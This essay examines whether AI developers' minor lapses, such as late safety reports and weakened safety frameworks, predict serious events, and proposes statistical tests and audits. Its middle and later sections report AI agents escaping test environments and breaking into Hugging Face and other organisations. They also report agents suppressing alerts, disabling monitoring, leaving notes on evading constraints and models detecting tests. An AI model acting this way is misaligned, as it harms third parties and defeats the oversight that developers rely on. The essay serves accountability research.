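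Researchers also have to choose which errors to avoid. Taylor argues in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* that accounting researchers typically give far more weight to false alarms than to missed cases, and that this limits how widely others can apply their work. A link that falls short of statistical significance may still justify a quick check, though it would be a poor basis for a sanction.

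A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors can use minor violations to choose which plants to visit if they rank plants by risk better than chance, even when the probability of a serious hazard at any one plant is low. Suppose inspectors will visit 400 plants this year, and 1% of all plants have a serious hazard. Visiting plants at random would find about four with a hazard. If plants with late reports are twice as likely as the average plant to have one, visiting 400 of those instead would find about eight.

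Sending every inspector to plants with late reports would be a mistake because most serious hazards may be at plants that report on time. Managers would also learn that reporting on time keeps inspectors away. If the regulator reserves some visits for randomly chosen plants, it can find some of those hazards and check whether late reports still predict serious ones.

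## The record of small and serious lapses at AI developers

A regulator would have few records for ranking AI developers by their minor violations, because no agency inspects these companies every quarter and issues citations. Most of their safety duties began as promises to governments or as commitments in a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these frameworks. But outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited, partly because no standard audit exists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

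A reasonable rule for classifying the record is to count a late report or a broken promise that did little direct harm as a minor lapse, and a case where a developer's AI system breaks into someone else's computers as a serious event. This rule leaves out other possible harms, such as those to vulnerable chatbot users, over which at least eight US states are suing OpenAI. The evidence also varies in strength. Some lapses are documented in published material that anyone can check, companies have admitted others, and some are only allegations.

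### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on safety, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

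The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable systems. The other ten companies averaged about 40%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

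A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the researchers gave one whenever they found too little public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Full marks can mean little too. Fourteen companies got them for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The scores therefore measure how well a company documents its safety work at least as much as how well it does that work.

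### Late and missing safety reports

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found them for only 31 models (3.6%), according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Nine of the 31 had results available by the time of release, and results for the other 22 came out afterward.

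The 3.6% figure probably overstates how secretive these companies are, because SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results for its other sizes and versions. A missing result also doesn't prove that a company skipped the test. DeepSeek, for example, says that it evaluates its models' safety and has testers attack them.

*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Seven published numerical safety results, and six compared the safety of new versions with that of earlier ones. The two studies use different units, so these figures are not directly comparable with the Chinese record, which looks far worse. A provider that published good results for one model and nothing for ten others could still count among the seven.

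xAI's published safety information for its model Grok 4.1 corrected an error in the company's earlier reporting. One could code that as a minor lapse, but a company that never rechecked its figures would have had nothing to correct and so would have a cleaner record.

### Changes to published policies

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such changes need their own category, because a company that lowers its own standard has not violated it. Counting the change as a violation would penalize Anthropic for making a pledge that other companies may never have made. But ignoring such changes would let a company keep a clean record by deleting each promise shortly before breaking it. These changes also reveal something different about a company, since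 dropping a central pledge is deliberate, while a report may be late because somebody forgot it.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies and checked whether the company's own account of each revision identified every significant change. The table totals his counts for six of the companies.

| Developer (revisions traced) | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Changes that the company's account did not mention at all |
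|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic (2) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 39 of 165 |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 16 of 59 |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 34 of 81 |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 13 of 21 |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Where a company had published an account of its changes, it failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

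Failing to disclose a change is closer to a minor lapse than the change itself is. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its commitments in version 3.0 but did not mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold partly through the example of AI doubling the pace of research. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

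The table makes Anthropic look more secretive than it is because Zhu left out five later or smaller revisions for which the company had published marked-up copies showing every edit. xAI explained none of its four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026. Zhu also relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model, to code the changes, and nobody else independently coded them, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern.

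*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some safety commitments had weakened without clear justification. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that grades AI companies on safety, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

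### Unauthorised access in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

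Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its system was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with the test, and it had found no effect on other customers' material. Although the known damage was limited, the event belongs in the serious category because hundreds of agents attacked another company for about two and a half days without being told to.

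This is the best-documented serious event at an AI developer, because the victim and the company responsible agree on the main facts. Public knowledge of it also depends less on the developer's openness than it does for most such events, since Hugging Face would have had reason to report a break-in even if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised access. These accounts are credible because they are admissions, but outsiders know of the cases mainly because the companies chose to report them.

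OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and found more incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau. OpenAI's record grew partly because the company began looking harder for incidents, much as the records of Arthur Andersen's former clients grew after Enron.

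### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames the Hugging Face attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. This is the organisational explanation for misconduct, but here it is an accusation that no court has tested.

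Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. He alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If a court accepts these claims, OpenAI will have had a record of smaller incidents in the same domain before the serious one.

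Even then, it would be hard to say how strong a warning those incidents gave. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. Bonta alleges several attacks besides the one on Hugging Face, but the public does not know how many of these incidents did any harm, or how many happened before July.

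Some of the alleged lapses came after OpenAI had tightened its security. On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These episodes suggest that a fault in OpenAI's controls remained after its first repairs. They don't show whether the company's culture or the difficulty of containing such systems caused the fault.

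OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the company said it had published a technical report since July, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

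OpenAI's reply has some merit, because if several labs have lost control of their agents, a culture peculiar to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. But the labs compete with each other, so they may face the same pressure to move fast. To show that OpenAI was worse than its competitors, Bonta would need to compare the rate per test at which each company lost control of its agents, and nobody has published those figures.

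The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the size of the penalty would be a poor guide to how serious the conduct was. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

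### Training pauses and a shelved release

The companies have also acted cautiously at times. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After the episode of 20 September, it announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

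These decisions are better evidence of care than a promise to do better, because a company that delays a new model gives up revenue and may fall behind its competitors. The shelved release is the most informative because OpenAI apparently acted on a warning from its own tests before the model could harm the public, which is evidence against a culture that always puts growth first.

However, all of these steps followed serious incidents that had become public. They may show that the companies learned from those incidents or feared regulators and customers. They are weak evidence of how careful either company was in June.

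Pauses also make later records harder to interpret. A company that runs half as many tests has fewer opportunities to lose control of an agent, so it could report fewer incidents without improving its safeguards.

### The developers compared

The table compiles the record and labels each entry by the strength of the evidence. A dash means the entry is unknown, not that nothing happened. "Indicators" are the 30 from the White House study.

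| Developer | Earlier gaps and minor lapses | Later serious event | Who brought it to light | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Documented: too little public evidence on 5 indicators (end of 2024). Alleged: missed signs of escaped agents (weeks before July 2026) | Admitted: agents broke into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face | A "warning shot"; it has since strengthened its safeguards |
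| Anthropic | Documented: too little public evidence on 6 indicators (end of 2024); 27 framework changes not mentioned (February 2026) | Admitted: models breached three organisations (from April 2026) | Anthropic | Misconfigured tests |
| Google | Documented: too little public evidence on 7 indicators (end of 2024) | Admitted: unauthorised access | Google | — |
| Meta | Documented: too little public evidence on 10 indicators (end of 2024); 34 framework changes not mentioned (2026) | Admitted: unauthorised access | Meta | — |
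| Microsoft | Documented: too little public evidence on 8 indicators (end of 2024); 13 framework changes not mentioned (2026) | — | — | — |
| xAI | Documented: no explanation of four framework revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | — | — | — |
| Nine large Chinese developers | Documented: safety results for 31 of 857 models, 22 of them late (2021 to September 2026) | — | — | — |

On this record, the companies with more minor lapses did not have more serious events. If anything, the pattern is the opposite, since OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best scores on the White House commitments and have the two best-documented cases of unauthorised access. With so few companies, this could easily be chance, and it does not show that keeping promises makes a developer more dangerous.

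Opportunity is part of the explanation. Several of the low scorers in the White House study mostly don't develop their own models, and a company that never tests agents with strong hacking abilities can't lose control of them. As with factories, the useful comparison would be incidents per test.

Disclosure habits probably matter at least as much. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times in a year. One keeps detailed logs, reviews them and publishes 27 cases, while the other keeps few logs and publishes nothing. An outsider would count 27 incidents at the more careful company and none at the other. The open company would also do better on any score that rewards publication, so openness alone could make good scores correlate with reported serious events.

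In the OpenAI case, Bonta alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time of the suit, about a third of the number it had given his investigators. If he is right, researchers relying on public reports would have missed most of the incidents, even though OpenAI had published a good deal about them.

xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The survey was voluntary, so their silence is not a violation, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about them and probably means more of their lapses are missed. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If investigators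 obtained incident counts and the number of tests run from Anthropic and other developers, researchers could begin to compare the companies' conduct instead of their openness.

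## Whether the corporate findings carry over to AI developers

Even if every AI developer published comparable incident counts, it would still be unclear how far findings from mines, factories and brokerages apply to them. Researchers have studied more than 27,000 mines and over a million financial advisers, but only twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models when the research organisation METR counted them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

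Some critics already treat small lapses as a sign of how developers will handle larger dangers. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 essay for the New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that OpenAI must show it can manage "today's simpler risks first". For example, the company released a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Adler pointed out that such a test can cost less than $10 in computing power.

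Skipping a test that cheap reveals more about a company than skipping an expensive one, because saving money can't explain it, though haste or forgetfulness could. But Adler was setting a condition for public trust, not trying to show that companies that skip cheap tests are more likely to cause disasters.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general argued in a letter that "multiple red flags" had preceded the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The letter, published in August 2026, cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Earlier tests had also revealed disconnected monitoring systems.

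These signs are more like a roof fall in an empty mine passage than a late report, so they are more plausible warnings than most lapses in the public record. But the attorneys general wrote with hindsight, and other developers' agents may have left similar notes without any attack following.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court could agree that OpenAI should have foreseen such an attack even if nobody had forecast it. The earlier record would have helped predict the attack only if someone could have used it in June to pick out OpenAI from its competitors.

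Others warn against inferring too much from broken promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company may loosen a published commitment while strengthening its internal practice, or because it has learned that the commitment was badly designed. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that companies' stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If so, whether a developer keeps its promises is weak evidence about its conduct.

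### The case for applying the findings

AI developers are companies, with managers, deadlines and safety staff who compete with other departments for time and money. The weak-controls explanation does not depend on what a company makes.

One team may also be responsible for many commitments. Suppose ten people at a developer write its safety reports, check its test environments and review its agents' logs. Cutting the team to five may both delay a report and let an agent's escape go unnoticed.

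AI developers face renewed commercial pressure with each release, much as a listed company faces a new profit forecast every quarter. Adler notes that after the Chinese developer DeepSeek made headlines in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "pull up some releases". A developer rushing to meet a launch date could neglect both its paperwork and its security checks.

People also carry their habits from one developer to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and experts move between developers and the organisations that study them. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. If coworkers can spread misconduct between brokerages, they could presumably spread lax or careful habits between AI developers.

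These similarities make some link likely, but it may be weak. Even among ordinary listed companies, Kedia and colleagues found only slightly more misreporting at those with worse violation records.

### The case against

A mine that skips a required gas test breaks a rule that also applies to other mines, but AI developers wrote most of their own commitments. A developer that makes many promises can therefore break more of them than a competitor does, yet still keep a higher percentage of its promises.

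California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them decide much of what those frameworks contain. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describing the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about it. The law therefore makes it easier to punish developers for breaking their promises, but it doesn't make those broken promises comparable between companies.

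A missed report may also reflect haste rather than disregard for safety. This is a good objection to the character explanation but a weak one to the organisational explanation, because a company too rushed to publish a report may also be too rushed to check whether a test environment is secure.

Senior staff may pay more attention to serious decisions than to routine reports. A junior employee might forget to publish a test result, while the chief executive and a safety committee decide whether to release a dangerous model. The lapse would then be weak evidence about the people who make the release decision.

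However, senior managers can't prevent an accident they don't know about. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Routine diligence matters a great deal if agents can escape during ordinary tests. Senior managers may also be less cautious than their safety staff, which is presumably why the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

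Another objection is that AI developers have no outside inspector comparable to the mine-safety regulator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated accountability under developers' voluntary commitments as "failing", because no outside body can demand a justification or impose consequences, but rated it as "strong" under the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI. These are one analyst's judgements, but the contrast is hard to dispute.

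Inspecting AI developers would also be harder than inspecting mines or nuclear sites. Rost points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas a test can reveal a model's dangerous ability but can't prove that the model lacks one. Some models can also detect a test and change their behaviour. These problems make any relationship between small and serious lapses at AI developers harder to measure, but they don't show that there isn't one.

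The objection that is hardest to answer from the corporate research is that AI systems change quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press account of California's lawsuit. A developer that safely contained last year's agents may therefore lose control of next year's without becoming any less careful. Its clean record would be weaker evidence of future safety than the clean record of a mine that keeps using the same machines.

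### What each explanation requires

The character explanation can apply only if the people responsible for visible lapses also influence the serious risks. This is more likely where a few leaders can override everyone else. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. That mismatch may reflect the leaders' character, but many executives under competitive pressure might behave the same way.

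Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the people involved are not negligent, and blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own performance. Researchers could test this by following safety managers and executives who change employers, as Kedia and colleagues did with chief executives. No such study of AI developers seems to exist yet.

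The organisational explanation applies only if the same weakness affects both small tasks, such as reporting, and serious ones, such as containing agents. The Future of Life Institute's grades offer some evidence that it does. Its panel graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades in every area. Good practice in one area therefore seems to go with good practice in others. But these companies may have more money for safety work, and a good impression in one area may have raised the reviewers' grades in another.

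The attorneys general cited a report that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If the same employees also prepared safety reports, overwork could explain both late reports and missed escapes. There is no public evidence on whether they prepared those reports.

A small lapse can escalate only if it makes later caution harder. A late report does not usually do this, because the company can publish it the following week. A growing backlog of unread agent logs might, especially if reading them could show that the company's earlier assurances were false.

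Safety frameworks could create a similar problem. A company that loosely interprets a trigger for stronger safeguards when releasing one model may find it awkward to interpret that trigger strictly for the next, because doing so would suggest the earlier release broke the rules.

OpenAI's record in 2026 could fit this pattern. In February, the Midas Project accused it of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

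After the July attack, critics told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached the framework's higher "critical" level, which requires safeguards before development can continue. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

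These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied breaking the law in February. Even if they are all true, lasting weaknesses in OpenAI's controls could explain them without escalation, as could rapid technical progress, which brings every developer closer to its thresholds.

Peer influence requires developers to copy one another's lower standards, and there is more evidence of this. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

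Companies under the same commercial pressure could make the same changes without copying each other. Researchers could check whether a developer was more likely to weaken a commitment soon after a close competitor had done so. Evidence that developers copy looser policies would not show that they are also more likely to lose control of an agent. If all developers lower their standards together, one company's record also does less to distinguish it from the others.

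Closer scrutiny creates the opposite problem, because it can make similar companies look different. Comparing developers by their recorded lapses works only if a lapse at any of them is about equally likely to become public. That is clearly not the case in late 2026, because California is suing OpenAI and the lawsuit will probably expose more of the company's lapses, even if its competitors have just as many.

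### Six developers are too few

Suppose researchers solve these problems and classify six developers by their minor lapses, finding three with poor records and three with good ones. Over the next two years, the three with poor records each have a serious event and the other three have none.

There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six: (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1). Only one matches the three with poor records. Even if minor lapses had no connection with serious events, perfect prediction would occur by chance one time in 20, or 5%.

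If one of the three predictions were wrong, the result would no longer be useful evidence. There are nine ways for exactly two of the three serious events to occur at developers with poor records, and one way for all three to. Together these are 10 of the 20 possible arrangements, so chance alone would produce at least two correct predictions half the time.

Testing several measures makes it more likely that one will seem to work by chance. If researchers tested five unrelated measures of minor lapses, such as late reports and unexplained policy changes, and each had a 5% chance of predicting perfectly by luck, at least one would do so about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

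Such a small study would also usually miss a real link, so failing to find one among six developers would be almost no evidence against it. If a poor record doubled the risk of a serious event from 20% to 40%, the perfect result would occur only about 3% of the time (0.4³ × 0.8³). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 developers in each group, far more than exist.

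### Many incidents at one company

Counting incidents instead of companies does not solve this problem, because many incidents can have the same cause. For example, one broken refrigerator can make 80 diners ill. Similarly, a few flaws in OpenAI's test environments could have caused many of the 80 or more incidents alleged in California's complaint.

Statisticians estimate how much independent information such data contain with this formula:

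effective number = total incidents ÷ [1 + (incidents per company − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar incidents at the same company are, from 0 (no more alike than incidents at different companies) to 1 (identical). Suppose six companies have 20 incidents each, for a total of 120. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of incidents is 120 ÷ 10.5, or about 11. If ρ is 1, it is six, the number of companies.

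A developer might run hundreds of separate test environments, just as a mining company may operate many mines. Researchers could check whether environments with near misses later had more serious escapes than others at the same company. This would give them a larger sample than comparing companies would, and it would remove the effect of any culture shared across the company. But it would not show whether late reports identify dangerous companies.

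### A test for AI developers

A useful study would begin with a common definition of an incident. It could, for example, count a near miss whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment without accessing anyone else's system, and a serious event whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. Developers would also need to report how many tests they ran and how long the agents worked, so that researchers could calculate incident rates.

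Minor lapses should be defined the same way for every company, regardless of what each has promised. In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. A definition of minor lapses should likewise specify what evidence would show that one had occurred. For example, researchers could count a safety report as late if it appeared after the model's release, whatever deadline the developer had set itself.

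Random audits would show how many incidents each developer misses. For example, if two developers ran the same number of tests, auditors could read the full logs of a random tenth of each developer's tests.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Incidents the company recorded in the year | 60 | 20 |
| Incidents the auditors found in their sample | 9 | 8 |
| Of these, incidents the company had also recorded | 6 | 2 |
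| Estimated share of incidents the company catches | 67% | 25% |
| Estimated true number of incidents | 90 | 80 |

Developer A recorded three times as many incidents as Developer B, but the two companies probably had similar numbers of actual incidents. The estimates would be rough with so few incidents in each sample, and larger samples would improve them. The auditors should not know the company's record in advance, and the company should not choose which logs they read.

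Internal near-miss logs would let researchers test whether small containment failures come before large ones. The logs should record when each event happened, when someone noticed it and what the company did next. Researchers would need logs from developers and test environments both with and without serious events.

Finally, forecasters should publish their predictions before the outcomes are known. Suppose one forecaster gives each of six developers a 20% chance of a serious event in the next year, while another gives 30% to the three with poor records and 10% to the three with good ones. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, averages the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower scores are better.

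If one developer with a poor record has the only serious event, the forecaster who used the records scores 0.117 and the one who ignored them scores 0.140. If the event occurs at a developer with a good record instead, the forecaster who used the records scores 0.183 and loses. One event can therefore decide the winner, so the forecasts would have to continue for many years or cover individual test environments.

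The Future of Life Institute's grades show why predictions need a clearly stated outcome. The reviewers graded safety practices. They did not estimate the probability of an attack or adjust for how many dangerous tests each company ran. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and ranked OpenAI second of nine companies. Someone who treated the grades as a forecast of serious events would have been wrong about OpenAI.

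### What new laws and auditors may provide

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Developers disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws should produce more published safety policies and some incident reports, but researchers would have trouble combining the reports if the states defined incidents differently.

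SB 53 also leaves out some of the most useful cases. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Since it did not cover a break-in by hundreds of agents, it is unlikely to produce a full record of near misses.

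In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state recommended safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Whether these proposals lead to comparable incident reports will depend on their details.

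Random audits are less certain. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's safety framework includes commitments to third-party audits, but an audit of a company's procedures may not examine a random sample of its tests. Developers would also have to agree on a common method before researchers could compare the results.

Lawsuits may produce the most detailed near-miss records. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve material on earlier unauthorised access, agents' notes and staff concerns about safeguards. But if such records come only from companies that have had a serious event, researchers will again have no comparison group. They would need the same records from developers that nobody has sued.

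Researchers could register forecasts of serious violations without any new law. Starting in 2027, they could publish one set of predictions based on each developer's amount of testing and another that also used its minor lapses. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets over several years would show whether the lapses added anything useful.
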